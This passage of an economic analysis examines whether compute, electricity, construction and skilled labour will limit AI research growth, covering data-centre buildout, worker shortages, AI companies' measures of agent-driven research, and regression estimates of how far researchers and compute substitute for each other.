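Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Both rates are so far higher than the forecast's 2.2-fold, which was also based on compute spending, in this case OpenAI's rise from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Higher rental prices probably explain only a little of the increase in dollars. Outside forecasters expect each company to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates would provide about four times as much computing power as a year before.

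This is stronger evidence against the trend that Second and Ho started from than against the slowdown they predicted. By the calculation above, longer lead times would have cut first-year growth only from 2.2-fold to 2.0-fold, a difference too small to see in data like these. The two laboratories have also been taking compute from other users, which they can do without waiting for new capacity. If OpenAI's threefold growth were the true trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in mid-2029 without the delays and in about 2033 with them.

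The largest single sites show a pause more clearly. The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. At the old pace, the record would have more than quadrupled in those 15 months. Two much larger sites should then return the record to its trend: Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in November 2027, and Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. If they open on time, the delay will have been harmless, with the same growth rate before and after. Epoch AI warns that future sites are more likely to open late than early.

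OpenAI's plans are compatible with either view. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company had contracted for, though not necessarily built, 10 gigawatts, a goal it had meant to reach in 2029. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reports the next target. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost about $950 billion, so OpenAI is in effect planning the trillion-dollar cluster for the date on which Second and Ho's trend puts it without any delay. Yet even this plan, OpenAI's most ambitious, implies slower growth in power. Going from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts in five years means growing 1.7-fold a year, well below the threefold growth of the past two years. OpenAI's computing will grow faster than its power because each new generation of chips does more per watt.

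### Electricity and permission to build

Compute can grow faster than its power supply, but only within limits. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven, so computing per watt at the largest sites has improved about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, new power has to grow about 1.75-fold a year for new compute to keep growing 2.5-fold. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. With a lead time of two and a half years, by the formula above, power companies would need to be building three times as much supply for AI as AI now uses.

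Developers usually have to queue for a grid connection. Before a utility connects a site that uses as much electricity as a city, it has to check whether the lines and power stations can meet the demand, and often has to build new ones. GlobeSt mentions "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for power without firm plans to build. These requests lengthen the queue and make it hard for a utility to know how much of the demand is real.

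When there is a queue in one place, developers mostly build somewhere else. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that US companies favour states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer rules. A pause on grid approvals would therefore do more damage in Texas than elsewhere, but developers could still go to another state or generate their own power. Smaller countries have less generating capacity to draw on. Thirty gigawatts would take up about 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, compared with a little over 2% in the United States.

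Cancelled projects also often turn out to have moved to another site or owner. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI turned down an expansion of its Stargate site in Texas, paused a British project because of energy costs, and dropped a site in Norway. It did this while signing contracts for 3 gigawatts in 90 days. Epoch AI's data now include an expansion at Abilene, owned and used by Microsoft, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents due in November 2027. If that is the expansion OpenAI turned down, the project only changed hands.

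Scattered local refusals probably work in the same way. When a county turns a data centre away, the developer loses the months already spent on that site, but the next county may welcome the tax revenue. If many places refused at once, developers would run out of good alternatives and refusals would start to reduce the total amount built. Generating power on site, the usual way around the grid, can also cause conflict with neighbours. Colossus runs almost entirely on natural gas, and Lockwood notes that its region had broken national air-quality limits for three years in a row before it opened.

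Developers can't avoid equipment shortages by moving. Every site needs transformers and switchgear, and a developer that gives up on the grid needs turbines from the same few makers that supply the power companies. These makers could build more factories. But as the podcaster Dwarkesh points out in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, such factories pay for themselves over decades, so at normal profit margins they are worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A turbine maker that expands for a five-year boom is left with an empty factory, while a chip designer can earn its money back on one good product. Equipment shortages therefore seem to be the obstacle most able to limit the total amount of new power, unless AI companies pay the makers enough in advance to cover the risk.

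Electricity supply doesn't seem to be limiting chip production yet. TSMC doesn't want to build plants for chips that its customers can't power, so it sent teams to the United States to look at their data centres and electricity supply. NOWnews reports that the findings were very positive. The customers had an incentive to make a good impression, but TSMC is still expanding, and it stands to lose tens of billions of dollars if it is wrong about the power supply.

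### Starting earlier, building faster

Second and Ho consider two ways they could be wrong, one of which is that investors may not wait for results. Investors could use better benchmarks, or measured relationships between compute and economic value, to predict whether the next step will be profitable. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. TSMC's 20 plants and OpenAI's 10 gigawatts of contracts suggest that much of this is happening. Such planning ahead is the main reason to doubt the 2035 date, which seems to require each step to wait for the previous one.

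Investors still look at results, though. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company commits capital "in tranches" against demand, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the large cloud companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep building ahead of demand after that, they have to borrow, spend their savings or raise money from investors, and lenders will want to see customers.

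Lead times could also get shorter. A government could pay to rush everything, and robots or AI designers could speed up construction, which Second and Ho call very speculative. Musk's proposed chip plant, Terafab, would test how fast a newcomer can go. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the plan is for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule Musk calls quite uncertain.

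Automated researchers could help first with the parts of a project that happen on a computer, such as designs, permit applications and working out why a new production line makes faulty chips. That would save months rather than years. Upgrading a chip plant takes two years, of which 12 to 18 months are spent waiting for ASML's machines. If AI halved the remaining 6 to 12 months of installation and adjustment, the upgrade would still take 18 to 21 months. To shorten the wait, ASML and its suppliers would have to build the machines faster, which takes workshops and experienced technicians that can't be copied like software.

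## Whether there are enough skilled workers

Growth in research capacity depends on three groups of people. AI researchers and engineers do the research. Engineers and technicians in the chip industry design chips and run the plants that make them. Electricians, pipefitters and other building workers build the plants and data centres. A laboratory can hire a researcher from a rival within weeks, but a new electrician needs four or five years of training, so extra funding adds workers much faster in some groups than in others.

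### Shortages and high prices

Employers who say they can't find workers often mean that they can't find them at the pay they want to offer. Most shortage forecasts also leave out changes in pay. They estimate how many workers employers will want at today's pay, subtract the number who will be available at that pay, and report the difference as a shortage. In practice, pay rises, more people take up the work, and employers manage with fewer workers.

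Suppose builders want 100,000 electricians at current pay and only 80,000 are available. If each 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more electricians and makes builders want 0.5% fewer, pay has to rise by 16% to close the gap, and about 93,000 electricians are employed. If each 1% rise attracts only 0.2% more, pay has to rise by 38%, and only about 85,000 are employed. A forecaster would report a gap of 20,000 in both cases, but the outcomes differ because of the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1%.

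Real shortages do occur. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron studied complaints about a lack of engineers in the 1950s. Demand kept growing and employers were slow to raise pay, so jobs stayed vacant even as pay rose. In this kind of shortage, an employer who offers the going rate still can't fill the job. If a job fills quickly at a very high salary, workers are available but expensive.

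### AI researchers and engineers

Epoch AI estimated that the total staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Whitfill and Wu found the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, using headcounts from the company database PitchBook. Anthropic has kept up this pace. Its headcount rose more than fivefold between December 2024 and September 2026, or at least 2.5-fold a year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing.

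These figures count all employees, including sales and finance staff, because PitchBook doesn't separate out researchers. Whitfill and Wu's estimates therefore hold only if researchers stayed a constant share of staff. At Anthropic, the share of staff in technical roles recently fell from 61% to 56% in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If total staff grew 2.5-fold over that year, technical staff grew 2.3-fold. "Technical" is also a broader category than "researcher". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "researcher" for anyone in the company's research organisation, including managers.

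The leading AI companies still employ few skilled workers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve. This implies that Anthropic has a little over 5,000 employees, of whom perhaps 2,800 are technical. If its technical staff grew 2.3-fold a year, it would number almost 80,000 in four years. US universities award only about 3,000 doctorates in computer science a year, so the leading companies can't keep growing at this rate by hiring only people with the usual training.

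AI laboratories have so far grown largely by hiring people who already had the skills. Moves between laboratories, such as Meta's hiring of OpenAI researchers in 2025, may spread ideas or put people in jobs that suit them better, but they do not increase the number of AI researchers in the world. A physicist or bank programmer who moves into AI does increase it, usually after some months of learning, but another field loses a skilled worker. Only newly trained people add to the total supply of skills, and an American doctorate takes five or six years. Headcounts at a few fast-growing laboratories therefore overstate how fast the world's supply of AI researchers is growing.

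Financial Express reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. Unless its technical hiring at least tripled, Anthropic is also training fewer beginners than before. The other 91% of its technical hires mostly learned their skills elsewhere.

Published shortage estimates don't help much in judging whether there are enough people who can improve the training of a leading model. Bain, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, predicted in 2025 that the United States would have 1.3 million AI jobs by 2027 and fewer than 645,000 people to fill them. Nearly all of those jobs involve applying AI in ordinary businesses, and people who can improve a leading model's training are a tiny fraction of the total.

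### More research or higher pay

If the supply of researchers responds slowly to pay, a company that doubles its research budget may simply pay the same people more. Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this for American science in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He used data from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, to measure how the incomes of scientists and engineers moved with national spending on research and development from 1968 to 1994, allowing for individual differences such as education.

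More government spending on research significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers. The effect was largest in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering, where much of the money went. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research public money buys could be 30% to 50% too high. On those figures, each extra dollar bought 67 to 77 cents' worth of additional research, and the rest went into higher prices for research that would have happened anyway. Companies that received no public money also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research.

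The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, $\varepsilon$. If spending on researchers grows by a factor $m$, then

$$\text{number of researchers}\times m^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}},\qquad \text{pay}\times m^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}}$$

For a tenfold increase in spending, this gives:

| Elasticity of supply | Number of researchers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5-fold | 6.8-fold |
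| 1 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 4 | 6.3-fold | 1.6-fold |

Later evidence is more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) compared industries across rich countries, and companies within France, using changes in defence budgets that had little to do with the state of each industry. It found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to spend 4% to 5% more of their own money on research. The companies employed more researchers, so the increase wasn't just higher pay. This study and Goolsbee's can both be right, because one industry can draw researchers from others within a few years, while the total number of scientists in a country, which Goolsbee studied, changes slowly.

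The same difference applies to AI. A laboratory that raises its offers while others do not faces a high elasticity, because it can hire from all of them. When every laboratory raises its offers, they all face the much lower elasticity of the whole field, and most of the extra money goes to people who already work in it.

That is roughly what happened in 2025. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some of his staff. In December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees. Both figures should be treated with caution. Altman had reason to make a competitor look desperate, the largest offers went to very few people, and stock awards gain value when a company's valuation rises, even if nobody decided to pay more.

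In 2026 the companies have even more money to compete for workers. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Its headcount still grew at least 2.5-fold a year, so Anthropic was clearly using the money to hire more people as well as to raise pay. It is much less clear whether the spending increased the number of researchers in the field as a whole.

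High pay is also less of an obstacle in AI than in the research Goolsbee studied, where salaries made up most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries account for around a third of the cost of training models. At that share, doubling their pay would raise the total cost by about a third. AI companies can afford that, but they can't hire more experienced researchers than exist, whatever they pay.

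### Chip engineers and technicians

More than two million people work in the semiconductor industry worldwide, according to the consultancy Deloitte, which predicted in 2023 that the industry would need another million by 2030. *Chipping Away* (2023), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, is the best-known American estimate. It projects that the US workforce will grow from 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030, and that 67,000 of the new jobs will go unfilled at current graduation rates. About 26,000 of these are for technicians, 27,000 for engineers and 13,000 for computer scientists. McKinsey estimated in 2024 that the gap would be 59,000 to 146,000 workers by 2029. The association represents chip makers, who would benefit from easier visas and public money for training. Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice to the same companies.

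Technicians can qualify in two years or less, often at a community college, and earn roughly $50,000 a year in the United States. Engineers need at least a four-year degree and typically earn more than twice as much. Learning to run a leading-edge process takes more years of work in a plant.

New plants need few of these workers. When TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three plants in Arizona, it expected them to create 6,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $11 million invested. The 67,000 workers in the forecast shortfall could staff 33 such plants, more than the 20 or so that TSMC is building and equipping at once. So even if the forecast is right, most of the missing workers would be in chip design, software and older plants.

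TSMC's first Arizona plant is an example of a real shortage of skilled workers. In July 2023 the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025, saying that too few local workers knew how to install its equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's building unions disputed that explanation and accused TSMC of using it to bring in cheaper labour. The plant began volume production in the last quarter of 2024. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that the share of usable chips in early production was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. By then about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, according to the New York Times.

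TSMC overcame a local shortage of skilled workers by transferring existing employees, which works for one plant but not for 20 at once. The scarce workers are the experienced ones who can start up a new production line and teach others to do it, and national totals don't count them separately.

Labour was not the main problem at other new American plants. Intel has pushed its Ohio plants back to 2030 or later to save money, and Samsung delayed its Texas plant because it lacked customers. In 2025 Intel planned to shrink from about 100,000 employees to 75,000, so thousands of experienced chip workers were looking for jobs while forecasters warned of a shortage. TSMC could not necessarily use them all, since many lived far from its plants or knew different processes.

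### Electricians and builders

About eight million people work in US construction. Data centres depend on electricians more than on any other construction trade. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, there were about 820,000 electricians in 2024, with median pay of $62,350. The Bureau expects their number to grow by 9% over ten years, with about 81,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change jobs.

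Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which wants data centres built quickly, said in 2025 that the United States might need to recruit and train half a million electricians over the next decade. That is an average of 50,000 a year, fewer than the annual openings the Bureau already expects.

The Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group for mostly non-union firms, estimates that construction needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026, down from its estimate of 439,000 for 2025. It calculates these numbers from forecast spending and uses them to argue for more work visas and looser training rules. Construction employment hardly grew in 2025, yet data centres were built at a record pace. Builders of homes and offices were cutting back, which freed workers for other sites.

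AI companies can outbid most other builders for workers. Meta expects its Hyperion site to employ 5,000 construction workers at the peak. Even if 5,000 people worked there for three years at a cost of $150,000 each per year, their labour would cost $2.25 billion. That is about 6% of the $35 billion cost of the somewhat smaller New Carlisle data centre, so doubling the builders' pay would raise the cost of such a project only slightly. Skillit, a construction recruiting firm, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that workers who moved to data centres often earned 25% to 30% more than before. Skillit has an interest in advertising such raises, but it is plausible that pay rose.

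Fast growth would use up this advantage within a few years. Building 20 sites like Hyperion at once would take about 100,000 workers. If a third of them were electricians, they would make up about 4% of the country's electricians. If this work then grew 1.75-fold a year, the rate at which new power for AI may have to grow, it would need the equivalent of 22% of today's electricians after three years and 38% after four. Prefabricated electrical rooms could reduce the number of electricians needed, because factory workers can assemble them faster and with less training. But apprentices who start now will qualify only around the end of that period, and few people will start an apprenticeship for a boom that might be over when they finish. A shortage of electricians is therefore likely to limit growth a few years from now, though for the moment it mainly causes local delays.

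### What AI companies measure

AI companies now report how much research work their agents do. Each measure has a weakness, and the companies have an incentive to report high figures because they are raising money from investors who value productivity.

The simplest measure is running time. OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its research staff only in June 2026, and by mid-August they worked 3.1 times as many. At Anthropic, according to Financial Express, agents across the company worked about six times as many hours as people that month, and 19 times as many in the research groups. These ratios measure delegation, as eWeek pointed out about OpenAI's, but they also show how thinly people now spread their attention. Someone who runs 19 agents and does nothing else has about three minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

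Anthropic's index of September 2026 instead tries to measure who is in charge. It uses a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August:

- Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
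- In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction.
- It works with full autonomy in none of it.

Anthropic took these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work, so the index could be wrong in ways outsiders can't check.

Even if the 26% figure were accurate and that part of the work took people no time, the same staff could do only 1.35 times as much, because the other 74% would take as long as before. For them to do ten times as much, agents would have to take over 90% of the work completely, but people still spend time on every task they supervise.

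The figures for output show how much depends on what a company counts:

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | more than 45-fold |
| Staff's highest estimates of their own speed-up, October 2026 | up to 12-fold |
| Median estimate in a staff poll, March 2026 | about 4-fold |
| Pace of model improvement, compared with before October 2025 | about 1.9-fold |

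The first figure comes from the filing that Business Standard describes. Anthropic reported the March poll of 130 research staff in *When AI builds itself*, and expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The last figure comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's calculation, and a range of 1.3 to 3 after METR allowed for other uncertainties. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, though with much uncertainty, and found that faster growth in compute didn't explain the speed-up.

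METR's estimate is the most useful of the four because it measures results and an outside organisation made it. It could still be too high, because it relies on tests that are easy to score and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show others how to speed up.

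A 45-fold increase in code is consistent with a twofold increase in progress. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people write much more of it, including tools and clean-ups that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. Progress is then limited by the parts of research that haven't become easier.

### The work that people still do

Choosing problems is part of the work that still falls to people. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into phases of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Researchers at Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated the model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only cases in which the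 human had chosen badly, the figures don't show that Claude chooses better in general.

In another of Anthropic's trials, agents worked on a way for weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two people closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The work still needed people who could choose a worthwhile question and judge whether a high score meant the problem was solved.

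A second task for skilled workers is reviewing AI's work. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company already uses an automated reviewer, but it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website.

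Companies can partly choose how much work people review. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks, and people see only about 50 of them. A company willing to take risks can leave almost all review to machines, so human review may not slow it down. Review would slow a company if it or its regulator required people to understand what they approve.

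Researchers usually develop this kind of judgement through years of doing the simpler work that agents have taken over. A third of the machine-learning managers Anthropic surveyed reported hiring less because of AI, which is consistent with the fall in junior hiring. If agents learn to choose problems well within a few years, having fewer junior researchers now won't slow research. If they don't, the companies will have fewer experienced researchers just when the supply of them limits progress most.

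### Which workers automation helps first

AI research involves no physical obstacles, and it often gives quick, clear feedback, such as whether the code runs or the model's score improves. So agents can relieve the shortage of researchers long before they can relieve the other two shortages. One team at OpenAI has already stopped holding help sessions for researchers whose experiments won't run, as attendance fell during 2026.

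Agents can do more of a chip engineer's job than an electrician's. They can help design circuits and search production data for the cause of a defect, but a technician still has to open the machine and replace the part. For an electrician, an agent can draw the wiring plan and order the cable, but the electrician still has to do most of the job. Robots are unlikely to take over this physical work in the first years of automated research.

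Automated research increases the demand for builders, because money that would once have hired researchers now buys computing. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, or about twofold every month. If that growth was steady and staff costs rose in line with headcount, by September the company was using computing worth about 20 times what it paid in salaries. The ratio of true costs is lower, because customer prices include a profit and salaries without stock leave out much of what staff earn. Every further doubling needs more chips in more data centres, which people still have to build.

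## Whether researchers and compute can replace each other: estimates from AI companies

If the number of automated researchers grows faster than the supply of chips, each one has less compute for experiments. They might compensate by running smaller, better-chosen experiments, in which case waiting a few years for new chip plants would hardly slow AI research. But if they still need to test ideas on models close to the size of the leading ones, research can't grow much faster than the stock of chips.

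### Small experiments or large ones

A training run a thousandth the size of the leading model's costs about a thousandth as much, so a laboratory that can predict the results of large runs from small ones can test about a thousand ideas for the cost of one full-size run. Forethought, a research group, points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so faster progress could also speed up the experiments that drive it.

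Past spending is also evidence against a tight limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the two- to threefold growth in staff at leading companies in recent years. If a laboratory spent half its research budget on compute, and compute per researcher then grew 100-fold, compute would get only 1% of the budget in the cheapest mix of inputs at an elasticity of 0.5, because researchers would have far more of it than they could use. Yet AI companies still spend more on compute than on salaries.

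The reply is that experiments have to grow with the models. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and few companies would risk a huge training run on a method they had tested only on small models. Compute hasn't become abundant for near-full-size experiments, because the models have grown with it. Whitfill and Wu add that better algorithms don't let a laboratory run more of these experiments on a fixed number of chips, since they make the leading model's training and the experiments more efficient by the same factor. Forethought's argument still holds for experiments that only have to reach a fixed level of performance.

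Even if compute limits software progress, it could still allow a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, at an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit ten years of progress into four months. The post also quotes Epoch AI, which expected compute to eventually stop a software-driven acceleration if researchers and compute are complements, but knew of no good estimate of how strongly they complement each other.

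### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity by looking at how AI companies changed their mix of inputs as prices changed. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the years they list for each company add up to only 25. The data vary a lot in quality:

- Staff numbers come from PitchBook and include people who do no research.
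- Pay comes from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early filings as a non-profit. For other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu pieced it together from job adverts, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary is 40% of total pay.
- The price of compute is the rental price, per unit of computing, of the chips each company was probably using.
- Training compute is Epoch AI's estimate for the models a company released that year. A year without a major release gets the previous year's figure.
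- Research compute is always one third of training compute.

The estimate assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, so the ratio of the inputs' marginal products (what one more unit of each adds to research) equals the ratio of their prices. With a price of $w$ for labour $L$ and $r$ for research compute $K$, the constant-elasticity formula gives

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1/\sigma}=\frac{w}{r}$$

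Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\sigma\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The last term is a constant, so the slope of the line is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, which allows for lasting differences between companies.

They also estimated a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, $E=xK/T$. Here $T$ is the compute that trains the leading model, and $x$ says how far researchers can extrapolate. If runs a thousandth of full size are informative enough, $x$ is 1,000. One such experiment costs $rT/x$, and the same reasoning as before leads to

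$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln T+\text{constant}$$

The results for both versions are as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
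| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

An elasticity of 2.58 would make compute and labour good substitutes. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase output.

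An invented example shows how the same history can imply either a high or a low elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour, while the size of a company's training runs and its research compute both grow 1,000-fold and its staff grows 2.5-fold. Compute per employee has risen 400-fold for a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies an elasticity of 2.6. But each full-size experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it has become 100 times more expensive relative to labour. The company runs the same number of these experiments as before, so experiments per employee have fallen only 2.5-fold, which implies an elasticity of 0.2.

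The choice between the versions therefore depends on how $x$ changes. If researchers learn to extrapolate further at the same pace as models grow, $x/T$ stays constant and the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to raw compute. If $x$ stays constant, each useful experiment takes more compute with every new generation of models.

Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the table is below 1, while the main estimate is above 1. The difference between 0.89 and 1 hardly matters in practice, because with equal weights 0.89 implies a ceiling of more than 300 times today's research. The drop from 2.58 to 0.89 is more worrying, because only the method of calculating compute prices changed. The standard errors are probably also too small, because the usual method for calculating them is unreliable with only four companies.

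### What the missing data do to the estimates

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu didn't observe. They took a ratio of research to training compute of one third from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. The ratio probably comes from figures that Epoch AI also uses, $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. But the $3 billion seems to include many trial runs, while Whitfill and Wu multiplied the ratio by the compute of released models alone.

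Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later produced better figures using documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. The documents give total spending on research and development compute. To estimate how much went to final training runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's training operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by the chip's hourly rent. For example, a run of $3\times10^{24}$ operations, on chips that reach a quarter of their peak speed, takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost a little under $7 million at $2 an hour.

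| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per unit of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12%. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments' share of computing is somewhat lower, because jobs fail and machines sit idle, so experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so, the values in the last column are 10 to 28 times the one third that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

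An error of that size matters only if the true ratio changed over time, because the constant in the regression absorbs any error that is the same every year. There are signs that it did change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

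In the raw-compute version, if the true ratio triples while labour becomes ten times more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is 0.48 higher than the estimate, since $\log_{10}3$ is 0.48. If the ratio falls by two thirds instead, the elasticity is 0.48 lower. The ratio would have to fall 38-fold to bring the elasticity down from 2.58 to 1, so this fault alone probably doesn't overturn the result.

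A bigger problem with that version is that it attributes all of the growth in compute use to the change in prices. Over the decade, pay rose and compute became cheaper, but companies were also learning that larger models worked better, which made compute more valuable to them at any price. The estimate of 2.58 is therefore probably too high. If labour became ten times more expensive relative to compute while the weight on compute, $a/(1-a)$, also rose tenfold, the true elasticity would be half the estimate, or 1.3.

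For the version with near-frontier experiments, the assumed ratio does much more damage. If $K$ is always $T/3$, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, and the equation reduces to

$$\ln L=\sigma\ln\frac{rT}{w}+\text{constant}$$

Research compute has dropped out, leaving only the question of whether companies hired more people as experiments became more expensive relative to labour. The regression's close fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, isn't reassuring either, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation Whitfill and Wu estimated. For the same reason, errors in training compute push the estimated elasticity down, possibly below zero, even if the true value is high. Reusing last year's figure when a company releases no major model creates this kind of error.

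A change in the ratio of research compute to final training compute could reverse the result. If research compute rose from a third of final training compute to nine times final training compute while labour became ten times more expensive relative to compute, the correction could be as large as 1.4, which would make the elasticity about 1.3 instead of −0.10. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assume a constant number of frontier experiments.

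They don't report whether the coefficient on $\ln T$ equals one minus the elasticity, as the equation implies it should. An elasticity of −0.10 requires a coefficient of 1.10, and a very different value would show that the model doesn't fit.

The near-zero estimate is therefore almost no evidence that compute is a bottleneck. The estimate of 2.58 is slightly better evidence that it isn't, but only for companies whose compute supply was growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and others, calls the findings inconclusive.

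### What spending can reveal

An earlier study of image recognition, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), found that compute already had an unusually large weight. The study collected 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 and compared those published around the same time. To measure each team's skill, it used a neural network trained on about 49,000 publications to predict how often a paper would be cited and the quality of the journal it would appear in.

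In the combined data, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skill with about 0.28% to 0.30%. Across all the estimates, a cost-minimising company would have spent 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute. By comparison, American universities spent about 4% of their research budgets on equipment and software.

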